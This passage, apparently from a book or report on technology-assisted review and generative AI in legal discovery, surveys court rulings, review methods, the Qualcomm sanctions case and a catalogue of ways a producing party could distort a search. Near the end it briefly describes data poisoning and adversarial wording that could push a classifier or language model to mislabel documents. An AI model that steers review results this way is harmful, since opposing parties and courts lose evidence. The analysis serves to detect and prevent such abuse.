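They also argued that MSL should have to show that its method was reliable under *Daubert*, the Supreme Court decision that requires trial judges to keep unreliable expert testimony from the jury. Peck answered that *Daubert* covers evidence at trial. Whether a jury may see an email depends on the email, not on how somebody found it. So a party does not have to prove that its software is scientifically sound before using it to answer a document request.

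The plaintiffs' best objection was that the plan did not specify how many relevant emails in the final sample of rejected ones would be too many. If 24 of the 2,399 were relevant, about 30,000 relevant emails would remain among the nearly three million that the software had rejected. Peck thought it was too early to set a limit. A single decisive email in the sample might require MSL to retrain the software, while several repetitive ones might not matter. His approach was sensible, but it left the plaintiffs with no agreed standard to hold MSL to.

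In April 2012, District Judge Andrew Carter rejected the objections and upheld Peck's orders, according to eDiscovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

### From a first approval to settled law

Three years later, Peck (2015) wrote in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* that it was now "black letter law" (settled law) that courts will let a producing party use TAR. He cited nine decisions, some of which only recorded what the parties had agreed.

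In *Dynamo Holdings*, a 2014 Tax Court case, the US tax authority called TAR an unproven technology. The court disagreed, and doubted that it should be deciding how parties review documents at all. It would not tell a party whether a paralegal or a senior lawyer should read its paper files, so it saw little reason to choose between people and computers. If the tax authority later had grounds to believe that the response was incomplete, it could come back to court.

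In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, a dispute between two mining companies, both sides planned to use the software. They agreed to show each other the non-privileged documents in their control sets, the random samples that people label to measure the software's accuracy rather than to train it. Each company would receive documents as well as produce them, so both had something to gain from openness, whereas in MSL's case only one side held millions of emails. In a separate opinion in the same case, Peck explained why he had appointed Maura Grossman, over Rio Tinto's objection, to help the court with disputes about TAR.

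A court can still stop a party from using TAR if the party has agreed to another method. In *Progressive v. Delaney* (2014), the parties had agreed that people would read the documents that matched certain keywords. Progressive later wanted to use TAR on those documents instead. The judge thought TAR was far more accurate than keywords or human review, but held Progressive to its agreement. In another 2014 case, *Bridgestone v. IBM*, a judge let Bridgestone make a similar change partway through its review.

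In 2016, English courts also accepted predictive coding. Mills, in *The Use of AI in Disclosure*, describes how the High Court endorsed it in *Pyrrho v MWB*, where both parties had agreed to use it. The court considered factors including cost, time, industry practice, and how accurate and consistent human reviewers are. Later that year, in *Brown v BCA Trading*, the court ordered predictive coding even though the parties disagreed about it.

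### Who chooses the method

In 2012, a Delaware judge came close to requiring TAR in what is known as the Hooters case. On his own initiative, he told both sides to use predictive coding or explain why they shouldn't. The defendant used it, but the plaintiff didn't, because it had too few documents to save much money.

In two other early cases, requesting parties asked courts to require TAR, and the courts refused. But the producing parties had already spent more than $1 million on other searches, so it was unclear what a court would do if asked before a search had begun.

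Pauline Hyles sued New York City, alleging that it had demoted her from a job in its finance department and replaced her with a white man. She wanted the City to use TAR, but the City preferred keywords because it was worried about TAR's price and doubted that the two sides could cooperate on a seed set. The City also had less to gain from TAR than a client paying outside reviewers by the hour, since its own salaried lawyers would read the documents.

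In *Hyles v. City of New York et al*, Peck (2016) agreed with Hyles that TAR was generally cheaper, more efficient and better than keyword search, and said he would have liked the City to use it. But he refused to order it, because the City's search had to be reasonable and proportionate, not the best available. He added that TAR might one day become so common that refusing to use it would be unreasonable, but that this had not happened yet.

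He relied on Principle 6 of the Sedona Conference, a legal research group whose recommendations judges often follow, although they are not law. Under this principle, the responding party is best placed to choose how to search its own electronic files. This is persuasive with regard to knowledge, since the City knew its own systems and Hyles's lawyers didn't. But it doesn't address motive, and the party that knows most about the files may also have the least interest in finding everything.

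In Peck's view, the City might have to search again if Hyles later showed that its production was deficient. Sedona Principle 7 puts that burden on the requesting party, so the two principles together let the producing party choose the search method and leave its opponent to prove that the method failed.

Companies may have less freedom in government investigations. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), prosecutors often demand details of a company's TAR procedures and sometimes insist that it apply generative AI before narrowing the documents with search terms.

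### How much openness courts expected

Peck thought MSL's openness had made it easier to approve the software. At a hearing before the plan existed, he had told MSL that it would have to give the plaintiffs its seed set, including the documents it had marked irrelevant. Otherwise they could argue that they were getting no relevant documents because MSL had trained the computer badly. He expected lawyers to show how they had labelled a document, but did not expect them to explain why.

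By the time of *Rio Tinto*, other judges had split over whether to order a party to share its seed set when the parties couldn't agree. In a housing finance case, a judge gave the plaintiff access to all of the seed set except privileged documents. In *Biomet*, a case about hip implants, the judge found no authority for ordering the company to share its seed set, but suggested that it reconsider its refusal.

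Some evidence suggests that openness can help catch mistakes. The judge in *Bridgestone* had said he expected full openness about the seed set, and in January 2015 the parties reported that some documents listed as unresponsive were responsive. A party that receives only the finished production cannot correct such labels.

Some lawyers object that the choice of training documents can reveal how a legal team thinks about its case, and should therefore be protected like the team's other preparatory work. Many of the documents will also be irrelevant, and a company would not normally have to show those to an opponent.

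Peck did not have to settle the argument in *Rio Tinto*, but he suggested that it mattered less than it had in 2012, because the seed set has much less influence in a continuous active learning review. He thought a requesting party could check the work in other ways: an estimate of recall at the end, gaps in the production, and samples of the documents that the search had rejected.

He also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword search or manual review, because parties might avoid it if they expected to spend more on arguments in court than they saved on reading. The City's position in *Hyles* partly supports this, since one of its reasons for choosing keywords was that it did not expect to agree on a seed set with its opponent.

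MSL had offered openness before any court had approved the software. Once courts routinely approved it, producing parties had less reason to make such an offer, and requesting parties had to find another ground for asking.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

The LinkedIn plaintiffs argued that they needed to know how well the search had worked. Their antitrust suit, on behalf of subscribers to LinkedIn's paid Premium service, accused the company of monopolising professional social networking. An earlier order in the case required each side to disclose whether it intended to use TAR to filter out unresponsive documents.

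According to ComplexDiscovery, LinkedIn handed over its 25 search strings on 15 May 2026 and disclosed that it would use aiR for Review, Relativity's language-model tool, on the documents they matched. The plaintiffs asked for more information on 23 May. LinkedIn then told them that it had used no seed or training set, that the tool would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each category of its results. The tool had 204,444 documents to review.

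The plaintiffs asked the court for three things:

- a ban on using the search strings to cull documents before the tool saw them
- an order to run the tool on the complete files of all 19 custodians
- figures on the tool's performance, including elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking its predictions

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three in an order signed on 30 June 2026. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) quote much of her reasoning in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*. On culling, she noted that the plaintiffs had never argued that the 25 strings were too narrow. She said they should ask for broader ones if they thought so, and gave the two sides 21 days to discuss it. Earlier courts had also let parties cull with search terms before using TAR.

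Running the tool on everything would have meant processing several terabytes of files, which Beeler found would be a substantial burden. The plaintiffs hoped that cheaper review would get them a larger search. But LinkedIn would still have had to pay to process and store the extra material, and to have people review some of it.

Beeler treated the request for performance figures as discovery on discovery, a demand for information about how the other side carried out its search. Courts disfavour such demands because the answers usually have no bearing on who should win and are rarely worth the expense. A party seeking this information must point to a "specific deficiency" in the production, not "mere speculation" that something is missing. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the collection, 204,444 documents, and Beeler held that this was not enough. LinkedIn had already told them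 more than the earlier order required.

DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this order the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. Peck, who had by then left the bench for that law firm, co-wrote the piece. The description is accurate, but the plaintiffs never objected to a language model making the final decisions, so the court did not have to decide whether one is good enough to make them. The order also does not bind any other court.

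Since at least *Da Silva Moore*, software had also been rejecting documents that nobody read. In that case, however, MSL's lawyers were to read everything the software selected, and the plaintiffs were to see the sample of what it rejected. LinkedIn's plan included a similar human check, but the plaintiffs would not see the results.

### A deficiency only one side can measure

The objection to this rule is that the plaintiffs must show something is wrong with the production before they can get the elusion figures, which are the most direct evidence of whether anything is wrong.

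Suppose LinkedIn's tool picked out 24,444 documents, all of them responsive, and rejected the other 180,000. If 1% of the rejected documents were responsive, the tool would have missed 1,800 and its recall would be 93%. If 5% were, it would have missed 9,000 and its recall would be 73%. The plaintiffs would receive the same 24,444 documents in either case.

A requesting party has other ways to find gaps in a production. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing the production with documents from other sources and recording any missing custodians or parts of email conversations. In *Hyles*, for example, the plaintiff said she had emailed a discrimination complaint to a City employee named Annie Long, and the City said there was no such complaint. Peck ruled that if the complaint turned up in Hyles's own emails, she could have a targeted search of Long's.

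That works for someone who used to work for the other side and remembers what she sent. The *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs had the same advantage, and Peck expected them to use it. People who paid for a LinkedIn subscription have no such memories, so they are more likely to notice a missing attachment than a whole subject that the search strings or the model's instructions failed to cover.

The usual defence of the rule is cost. If every requesting party could demand an account of the search, many cases would involve a second legal dispute, over how the documents were found. An elusion figure might lead to a dispute about the sample, then to a demand to see the documents in it. This danger is real, but it is a weaker reason for withholding figures that a party already has. LinkedIn planned to have people check samples from every category, including the documents marked unresponsive. If those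 samples were random, it could estimate elusion by dividing the number of responsive documents found in the unresponsive sample by the size of that sample.

The protection for lawyers' work also applies more strongly to some disclosure requests than to others. The instructions a lawyer writes for a language model explain what the case is about and which facts matter, so an opponent could learn a lot from them. But a report that checkers found 12 responsive documents in a sample of 1,500 would reveal almost nothing about legal strategy.

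Defenders of the rule can also point to Rule 26(g), which lets a court punish LinkedIn's lawyers if they signed without making a reasonable inquiry. ComplexDiscovery argues that when nobody reads most of the documents, a reasonable inquiry has to consist largely of careful instructions, sound sampling and good records. The threat of punishment gives lawyers a strong reason to do the checks properly, but a court can only punish failures that somebody discovers, and Rule 26(g) gives the other side little help in discovering them.

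A better argument for the result in *Schulte* is that the rule is not specific to AI. Requesting parties have not usually received error rates for teams of junior lawyers either, and the Redgrave trial suggests that those rates could be alarmingly high. If courts demanded figures only from parties that used software, they would reward parties that measured nothing. The consistent alternative would be to ask anyone who searches a large collection, by any method, for a basic estimate of recall, but no court in these cases did this.

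The parties can also agree on what to disclose before the search begins. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts *Schulte* with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the two sides agreed to share their prompts, validation figures and elusion rates. The order in *Schulte* required LinkedIn only to give notice that it was using TAR, and by the time the plaintiffs wanted more, they had little to bargain with.

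Even if Beeler had granted the request, the plaintiffs would have learned less from the figures than they might have hoped. Elusion among the 204,444 documents would not have measured how many relevant documents the 25 strings had already removed, and LinkedIn's own reviewers would have judged the sample. The discussion of search strings that Beeler did order may have given the plaintiffs a better chance of finding a large loss of relevant documents.

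### Gormsen v. Meta

Six months before *Schulte*, the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, dealt with a similar disagreement in *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others* (2025). Gormsen represents an estimated 46.6 million Facebook users in a claim for roughly £3 billion. She alleges that Meta made people hand over data about their activity elsewhere online as a condition of using Facebook.

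Gormsen's side wanted a wide search and argued that Meta could manage one if it used generative AI. Gormsen's expert described a process built around aiR for Review, the tool LinkedIn later used, but with more human reading. People would read every document the model scored as relevant, use continuous active learning to work through the borderline ones, and check a limited number of those the model rejected.

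Meta preferred to narrow the collection with agreed search terms and then apply continuous active learning to the narrowed set. Its expert said the language-model tool could handle only about 250,000 documents in a run and 600,000 in a queue, so Meta would have to split up its collection. One of Meta's lawyers described an approach led by generative AI as experimental, and knew of no English case in which it had replaced human reviewers in the first round of review.

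The tribunal accepted Meta's plan as workable and declined to require any particular tool. It shared Meta's doubts about whether the language model could handle a case of this size. But it did not regard AI as experimental when it supplements and assists human review, and it expected the technology to save a good deal of time and money in many cases. That is a narrower role for AI than in *Schulte*, where the model's decisions were final unless someone changed them after a sample check.

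The tribunal was slightly more favorable to requesting parties on cost than Beeler was. It accepted that a search once out of proportion to a case may now be reasonable because TAR has made searching cheaper. It added that the savings don't fully resolve complaints about burden, since software can't handle every kind of document and people still have to do much of the work.

The larger difference is in how the tribunal supervises the search. It required Meta's law firm to put one solicitor in charge, with a personal duty to the tribunal to ensure the work is done properly. It recommended that this solicitor stay off the team arguing the case, so that they could resist colleagues who want to withhold documents. Both the solicitor and a representative of Meta must sign a statement that the disclosure is true. At the end, Meta must also report what it did, what the work cost and what went wrong.

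The tribunal also recommended a written protocol for the reviewers, logs of who reviewed what and when, and checks on reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. It set a timetable for Gormsen's side to challenge Meta's search terms before the main review, because adding terms afterwards tends to mean repeating work.

Most of this still depends on Meta's own lawyers. The tribunal did not order Meta to show Gormsen the protocol or any error rates, but it told Meta to be ready to disclose the protocol if the tribunal later decided it needed to see it. Gormsen may therefore be able to see Meta's instructions without first proving that documents are missing, unlike the LinkedIn plaintiffs.

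## Reading a huge production with machine help

The party that receives a production, such as a plaintiff's law firm, a regulator or a prosecutor, may have millions of documents to read. It wants to find the few that could decide the case, rather than everything responsive, and to learn early whether anything is missing. Unlike the producing party, it benefits from what it finds, so it can reasonably stop when reading another document is no longer worth the cost.

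### Sorting what arrived

The first job is to deal with repeats. The producing party has usually removed exact copies by comparing file hashes, but drafts and forwarded messages remain, because changing one character changes the hash. To find these near-duplicates, software can split each document into overlapping runs of three words and measure the proportion of runs two documents share. Suppose two drafts of a 1,000-word contract differ by one word in the middle. Each draft has 998 runs, and the changed word affects three of them. The drafts share 995 of the 1,001 distinct runs they contain, or 99.4%.

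A reviewer can read one draft and then look only at the differences in the others. Grouping near-duplicates is safer than deleting them, because a single changed word, such as an added "not", can reverse the meaning. Extra copies can also be evidence of who had a document. A plaintiff will want to know that a warning about the brakes was in the chief executive's mailbox, even if an identical copy came from an engineer.

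The recipient can then rank the documents by issue with CAL or a language model, the same tools the producing party might use. In the brake case, the plaintiff could rank the production once for evidence of what the company knew and again for evidence of who decided to keep selling the car. The labels should reflect importance rather than responsiveness, because most of the production ought to be responsive already. The next section describes an airline antitrust case in which it wasn't.

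Clustering software can group documents by topic without labels. It puts documents with similar wording together and lists the words that distinguish each group. A reviewer could set aside a group of canteen menus after checking a few, and might notice a group full of the word "Heron" before knowing that Heron was a car. This is especially useful to a recipient, which can't simply ask the company's engineers what their code names mean. But one unusual email rarely forms its own group, so a reviewer who dismisses whole groups may miss it.

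Email threads are easier to rebuild. Most emails carry an identifier, and a reply usually records the identifier of the message it answers. Software uses these identifiers to link the messages, or subject lines and quoted text where identifiers are missing. The last email often quotes all the earlier ones, so a reviewer may be able to read only that one. Someone still has to check side branches and attachments, which the last email may not include.

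The recipient can then sort the documents by date and compare the resulting timeline with known events, such as a failed brake test. File dates need some care, because copying a file can change its recorded creation date.

### Asking questions of the production

Some newer tools let a lawyer type a question, such as "Who knew about the overheating before the launch?", and return a written answer that cites documents. A language model can't take in millions of documents at once, so these tools typically work in stages:

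1. Search software finds passages that seem related to the question.
2. The tool passes the best matches to a language model.
3. The model writes an answer and cites a document for each statement.
4. The lawyer opens the cited documents and checks that they support the answer.

The last step is essential because, as PLC Magazine (2026) warns, generative AI can produce plausible but incorrect output that people need to verify. A cited document may exist but not support the sentence that cites it. A lawyer can find that mistake in a minute or two by reading the document.

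An answer that something didn't happen is much harder to check than an answer that something did. If the tool answers that the finance director knew in March and cites an email from the director discussing the problem, the lawyer can confirm the answer by reading the email. If it answers that nobody objected to the launch, the lawyer knows only that the model found no objection in the passages it received. Someone may have objected in words that the search didn't match, or the producing party may never have handed over the objection.

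The lawyer can reduce the risk of missing a passage by running more searches or ranking the whole production for signs of disagreement, but neither method can find an email that isn't in the production.

### What public investigators have done

The UK's Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery, used review software in its investigation of the engine-maker Rolls-Royce, which had handed over about 30 million documents. According to the SFO's *AI powered 'Robo-Lawyer' helps step up the SFO's fight against economic crime* (2018), this was the first use of AI in a UK criminal case.

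The software scanned for documents that might be legally privileged, not for evidence of guilt. Investigators are not allowed to see privileged documents, and independent barristers had previously done this work. The SFO reported that the software could process more than half a million documents a day, 2,000 times as fast as a lawyer. At that speed, 30 million documents would take less than 60 days. The SFO's comparison implies that a lawyer reads about 250 documents a day, or 31 an hour, which is believable given the reading speeds in other reviews.

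The SFO also said that AI gave a lower error rate than lawyers working alone, but it published no error figures with the claim. A mistake by the software could expose a confidential document to investigators or keep useful evidence from them. The barrister Caldwell adds that Rolls-Royce was not a typical criminal case. Both sides were working towards a deferred prosecution agreement, under which a prosecutor suspends charges while a company meets agreed conditions. A suspect trying to hide something might cooperate less. *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (Fisher, 2025), an independent review for the government, repeats an earlier finding that sophisticated criminals label incriminating documents as privileged.

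After the pilot, the SFO began using a broader system called Axcelerate on all new cases. It removes duplicates, groups documents by subject and organises timelines. Fisher reports that the average SFO case now has around 5 million documents and the largest has 48 million. In 2018, the SFO mentioned one case with over 50 million documents and another larger than that case and Rolls-Royce combined, so the two sources may use different counting methods.

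In England and Wales, the prosecution has to give the defence any material that might reasonably be considered capable of weakening the prosecution's case or helping the defence. Investigators also have to list the relevant material they don't plan to use as evidence. In one investment fraud case that began in 2015, City of London Police wrote about ten lines on each of almost 11,000 items and signed off the final list in 2023.

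Nobody could do that for the SFO case known as BGC01, which involved about 8.5 million documents. Search terms alone produced more than 140,000 hits. Fisher describes how ordinary software was used in this case to list details such as each document's author, date, recipients, subject line and attachments. That takes a few hours at most, but the defence may learn very little from a subject line about what an email contains.

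The UK tax authority has piloted generative AI to write fuller descriptions of documents. Fisher worries that it could invent details, or leave out something that a person who knew the case would have noticed. An omission could be worse for a defendant than an invented detail, because the defendant may never ask to see a document whose description sounds dull.

The savings could be large. The Law Gazette reports that disclosure took up a quarter of the SFO's 2023 budget, and that a minister has confirmed a successful SFO trial of TAR. Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026) reports that the government accepted 35 of Fisher's 45 recommendations in July 2026. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) promises to make clear in the official code that investigators may use software to identify relevant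 material without a person reading every item. It also promises a protocol for using AI and a forum to agree on measures of accuracy. The forum had not yet been set up, so the government accepted the principle before anyone had agreed how accurate the software needed to be.

### Inferring what is missing

Rolls-Royce supplied the 30 million documents itself. If it had left any out, sorting the rest more quickly would not have brought them back. A recipient has to look for indirect signs that a production is incomplete:

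| Sign | How to look for it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Broken thread | List messages that replies refer to but the production lacks | The message was privileged, or someone had deleted it routinely |
| Missing person | Compare senders and recipients with staff lists and the list of custodians | The producing party kept only a colleague's copy of each shared email |
| Gap in dates | Count each person's documents by month | The person was on leave or had changed jobs |
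| Document from elsewhere | Check whether the production includes emails that a supplier or former employee also has | The producing party no longer had its copy |

Software can largely handle the first three, but it needs some trace of the missing material, such as a reply to an absent message. If the producing party left out the whole conversation, there may be no such trace, and the production could look complete even though an entire subject is missing.

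Documents from other sources can expose such a gap, and enough of them also give a rough estimate of recall. Suppose a supplier provides 50 relevant emails that it exchanged with the carmaker, and the carmaker's production contains 40 of them. That suggests recall of 80% for emails of this kind, with a 95% interval of about 66% to 90% if the 50 are like a random sample. It gives little information about recall for the carmaker's internal memos, which the supplier never received.

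A recipient that can name a missing document also has a stronger position in court, where a judge is likely to ask it to identify a specific deficiency in the production.

### Qualcomm v. Broadcom

In October 2005, the chip company Qualcomm sued its rival Broadcom, claiming that Broadcom infringed two patents by making products that followed H.264, a technical standard for video. The Joint Video Team (JVT) had developed the standard and released it in May 2003. Companies that took part were expected to disclose any patents the standard might need, and to license them free or on reasonable terms. If Qualcomm had taken part while the JVT was writing the standard, it could not sue Broadcom for using it.

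Broadcom asked for documents about Qualcomm's role in the JVT. Qualcomm agreed to produce any that a reasonable search could find, and said it had first attended a JVT meeting in December 2003. It then put forward two employees in turn to testify as the person who knew most about the subject. Both wrongly denied that Qualcomm had been involved before the standard came out. Nobody had searched either witness's computer, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion for Sanctions* (2008).

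Broadcom had one document that suggested otherwise. A report submitted to the JVT in December 2002 listed the email addresses of the members of a mailing list called avc_ce, and one belonged to Viji Raveendran, a Qualcomm engineer. Qualcomm's lawyers replied that this didn't prove she had received any emails from the list, let alone read them.

There was also a gap in the records Qualcomm had found of its employees attending JVT meetings. They began in December 2003, and none came from the period when the JVT was writing the standard. Judge Rudi Brewster called this inexplicable in the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order on Remedy for Finding of Waiver* (2007), but by then he had seen the missing documents. Before the trial, the gap was also consistent with Qualcomm's story that it had joined late, though the mailing list gave Broadcom a reason to doubt that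 explanation.

The trial began on 9 January 2007. While preparing Raveendran to testify, Adam Bier, a junior lawyer for Qualcomm, found an August 2002 email welcoming her to the avc_ce list. On 14 January, he and Raveendran searched her laptop for "avc_ce" and found 21 emails from November 2002 about the standard. Bier told his supervisors, but the trial team decided that Broadcom had not asked for such emails and did not hand them over.

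Four days later, another Qualcomm lawyer, Stanley Young, told the judge that there was no evidence that any email had been sent to the list. On 24 January, Qualcomm's lawyers asked Raveendran only whether she had "any knowledge of having read" emails from it. Broadcom's lawyer then cross-examined her, and she admitted that she had received some. Qualcomm handed over the 21 emails during the lunch break.

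Two days later, the jury found that Broadcom had not infringed the patents. It also advised the judge that Qualcomm had lost the right to enforce them. Qualcomm kept insisting that its search had been reasonable, but in April it admitted that it had never produced thousands of relevant documents. By the end of June, it had searched the email archives of 21 employees and found more than 46,000 documents, totalling over 300,000 pages. It had earlier given Broadcom 1.2 million pages of marginal relevance.

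The new documents showed that a paid consultant had been attending JVT meetings for Qualcomm since January 2002. He sent reports to several employees, including the first witness who had denied any involvement. Another employee explained in an April 2002 email that the engineers took turns going to the meetings.

Brewster declared the two patents unenforceable against anyone. An appeals court later limited the ruling to products that use H.264. In January 2008, Magistrate Judge Barbara Major found that Qualcomm had intentionally withheld the documents and imposed an $8.5 million sanction, which Qualcomm did not appeal. She also sanctioned six of its outside lawyers and referred them to the California State Bar.

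Brewster set aside the sanctions against the lawyers in March 2008 because Qualcomm's claim of privilege had kept them from using their communications with the company to defend themselves. After about fifteen months of further evidence-gathering, Major decided not to sanction any of them. In the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Declining to Impose Sanctions Against the Responding Attorneys* (2010), she found that they had made serious mistakes but had not acted in bad faith. Fifteen Qualcomm employees had told them, on 31 occasions, that the company had not taken part or probably had not.

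Major also found that Kevin Leung, the lawyer who signed the discovery responses, had made a "reasonable, although flawed, inquiry". He had asked for the witnesses' files, but Qualcomm's paralegals told him that these would only duplicate the company's central files, and he accepted this without checking. Nobody compared employees' travel records with the locations of JVT meetings. A lawyer could therefore satisfy Rule 26(g) even though the search had missed more than 46,000 documents.

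The main problem with the original search, which did not use TAR, was that Raveendran's laptop had never been part of the collection. Better review software would not have solved this. Broadcom could have read all 1.2 million pages perfectly without finding the 21 emails, and Qualcomm would have missed them even if it had tested its search by sampling the documents it had rejected. Once someone searched the laptop, a single search term was enough to find them.

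The membership list helped Broadcom because a copy existed outside Qualcomm's control. Other outside evidence could have misled Broadcom. Five people who didn't work for Qualcomm, including the JVT's chair and a Broadcom employee who took part in the JVT's work, believed Qualcomm had not been involved while the JVT was developing the standard. Their failure to notice Qualcomm was weak evidence that it had stayed away, whereas the list recorded a specific address at a specific time. Even so, Qualcomm explained the list away until one of its witnesses had to answer a direct question under oath.

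## Where the producing party can distort the search and its reported accuracy

Qualcomm's search missed more than 46,000 documents, though it did not use review software. Guha and colleagues used the facts of that case to work out what else could have gone wrong if Qualcomm had searched with TAR. Like computer security researchers, they looked for the worst thing someone could do to a system before anyone does it. Their 2022 catalogue lists six weaknesses: unrepresentative training examples, text that misleads the software, several requests combined in one model, a badly chosen stopping point, accuracy figures averaged over different kinds of documents, and the private test data that companies accumulate from earlier lawsuits.

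Most of their examples are hypothetical. They say that nobody has enough data to know how often parties abuse TAR, and that almost every weakness can also result from an honest mistake. An outsider can rarely tell abuse from a mistake. Either way, the requesting party loses the same documents, but a court will punish deliberate concealment far more severely than a poor choice of settings.

Guha and colleagues worry about software in particular, for several reasons. A reviewer who misunderstands a request misjudges only the documents assigned to that reviewer, while a badly trained model repeats the mistake across millions of documents. A recall figure and technical language may reassure a judge who would have questioned a human search. An unusual setting in a program is also easier to overlook than a deleted mailbox.

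### Documents removed before the software runs

Guha and colleagues say little about culling documents before the classifier runs, though it may lose more responsive documents than any of the six weaknesses they describe. In the collection where Mahoney and colleagues tested the lawyers' keywords, culling with those keywords would have removed about two-thirds of the responsive documents.

A party can easily exclude relevant documents by accident. Its lawyers may choose formal search terms that the engineers never used, overlook an employee who worked on the project, or exclude a file type because it normally contains only system files. If the party measures recall only on the remaining documents, the accuracy figures won't reflect the loss. A requesting party is more likely to notice it in the production itself, for example if a known code name never appears.

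Guha and colleagues recommend that parties disclose how they excluded documents, including any whole categories such as Windows system files. A random sample of the excluded documents would show roughly how many were responsive. Courts have disagreed about whether a party may use search terms to exclude documents before using TAR, and the Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer* (2023) lists decisions on both sides.

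### Training examples that don't match the collection

If a kind of responsive document is missing from the training examples, or appears there only as unresponsive, the classifier will probably give it low scores. In one of the Qualcomm hypotheticals, the unresponsive examples include messages from several mailing lists. The classifier may then learn that mailing-list emails are unresponsive and put emails from the one relevant list near the bottom of the ranking. This could happen unintentionally even with an honest random sample, because most mailing-list email has nothing to do with a lawsuit.

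Other uses of machine learning have the same problem. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that commercial speech-recognition systems made more mistakes with Black speakers of African-American Vernacular English than with speakers of Californian English. This was probably because white Californians had supplied too much of the training data.

Near-duplicate documents can also unbalance a training sample. Backup systems may save dozens of slightly different drafts of one email, and software that removes only exact duplicates will keep them all. If the email is unresponsive, a random sample may contain many versions of it, and the classifier will learn to associate its vocabulary with unresponsiveness.

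Drafts caused a different accident in *Oracle v. Google*. Google's lawyers wanted to withhold an important email on the ground that it was part of their preparatory work, but automatic backups had saved snapshots of it while somebody was writing it. The snapshots lacked the usual signs of a privileged message, so Google's screening software missed them and Google handed over eight, which hurt Google itself.

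A poor set of examples does more damage in some methods than in others. The experiments on seed sets suggest that it usually matters little in continuous active learning (CAL), because each new responsive document corrects the classifier. Guha and colleagues accept that CAL is less vulnerable than simple active learning, though they consider the evidence mixed. CAL could still miss a group of documents that share almost no vocabulary with anything the reviewers have found. Computer scientists call this the missed-cluster effect.

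One warning sign is a large group of similar documents from which nobody has labelled any examples. The producing party can look for such groups by clustering the collection before training and taking examples from every cluster. Mahoney and colleagues found that this improved performance. The requesting party can't see the clusters, so it has to ask whether anyone checked them.

A requesting party may not succeed by challenging the labels directly. In *Winfield v. City of New York*, a suit alleging that an affordable housing programme discriminated against minority applicants, the court had directed the City to use TAR to speed up a slow search. The plaintiffs complained that the City had trained the software badly to recognise responsive documents. The judge examined the process in private and disagreed with them, but ordered the City to explain more about the training and to share some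 unresponsive documents.

### Text the software cannot read properly

Review software works on extracted text, so a document that a person can read easily may reach the classifier almost blank or full of nonsense words. When Guha and colleagues ran a heavily compressed image of an email through character-recognition software, the software left out an entire line.

Ordinary office work produces files like this. Lawyers often black out the confidential parts of a document by printing it, marking it and scanning it, which replaces accurate electronic text with whatever the recognition software can recover. Old recognition software and faint scans make the result worse. Spelling mistakes in hurried messages have a similar effect, because a simple classifier treats a misspelled word as a different word.

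Preparing the text can also remove useful words. Some programs keep only the most common words in a collection and replace the rest with a single "unknown" marker. Keeling and colleagues, for example, kept 20,000 words in a 2019 comparison of learning methods. A rare code name such as "Heron" might be replaced, and the classifier could then never learn that it matters. Leaving out rare words is a normal way to simplify a model, so a judge who discovered the setting would struggle to decide whether anyone had chosen it in bad faith. Guha and colleagues consider this one of the hardest weaknesses to detect, because the documents themselves look normal.

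Their catalogue also covers deliberate changes to documents. In data poisoning, someone plants or alters training documents so that the classifier learns to label documents incorrectly. An adversarial example is a document altered so that an already trained classifier mislabels it. A language model processes a document's full text along with the lawyer's criteria, so wording in the document can influence its relevance label.

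Courts already have rules against tampering with evidence. In *Guarisco v. Boh Bros. Construction Co.*, a court punished a party for digitally altering a photograph, and existing rules would also cover an altered email. Tampering could also be exposed by comparison with another copy, which somebody may have.

Badly extracted text is easier to find than a strange vocabulary setting. If the text extracted from a twenty-page report has only forty words, or consists mostly of words in no dictionary, the extraction has obviously failed. The producing party can list these files and have people read them. It can also compare the extracted text of a small random sample with the original pages, which might reveal a missing line that a word count would not.

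### Several requests in one model

A lawsuit may involve dozens of document requests. Training a separate classifier for each would multiply the cost, so a party may train one to find documents responsive to any of them. Guha and colleagues imagine one request covering 100,000 documents about patent filings and another covering only 21 about Qualcomm's role in the standards group. The 21 make up 0.02% of the responsive documents, so errors on them have very little effect on the classifier's training.

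A reader could not detect the failure from the recall figure. If the search found 80,000 of the patent documents and none of the 21, its recall would be 79.98%. Finding all 21 as well would raise it only to 80.00%.

Machine-learning researchers call this hidden stratification, meaning that a model performs well on average but fails on a group of cases that nobody measured separately. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues observed it in programs that classified chest X-rays. The programs often failed on images without a chest drain, a tube that doctors use to remove air or fluid. They had apparently learned to look for the drain rather than the illness, which made them unreliable for patients who had not yet been treated.

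By contrast, Cormack and Grossman found that CAL achieved high recall on each facet when they simulated reviews of topics with several facets. Guha and colleagues cite this paper, *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015). A plausible reason for the result is that as reviewers work through the most common kind of responsive document, fewer of that kind remain unread, so less common kinds can rise to the top of the ranking.

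Guha and colleagues reply that researchers should test more collections, request sizes and learning methods before dismissing the problem. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Cormack and Grossman were testing CAL, whereas the party in the Qualcomm hypothetical uses simple active learning and leaves the remaining decisions to the classifier. Facets of one topic may also share more vocabulary than two separate requests do.

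The 2015 result is therefore good evidence that combining requests need not ruin a CAL review, but it is less reassuring about a classifier that sorts unread documents. The result also depends on the review continuing long enough, because a team that stops as soon as its overall recall reaches 75% might stop before documents from the smallest facet have risen in the ranking.

A requesting party should be suspicious if one of its requests has produced almost nothing, especially if the other side reports a single recall figure for all of them. The producing party can measure recall separately for each request, or run a separate search for the smallest ones. But Guha and colleagues point out that a requesting party could abuse this remedy by writing many overlapping requests and insisting on a separate model for each, just to make the search more expensive.

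### Labels that are too generous

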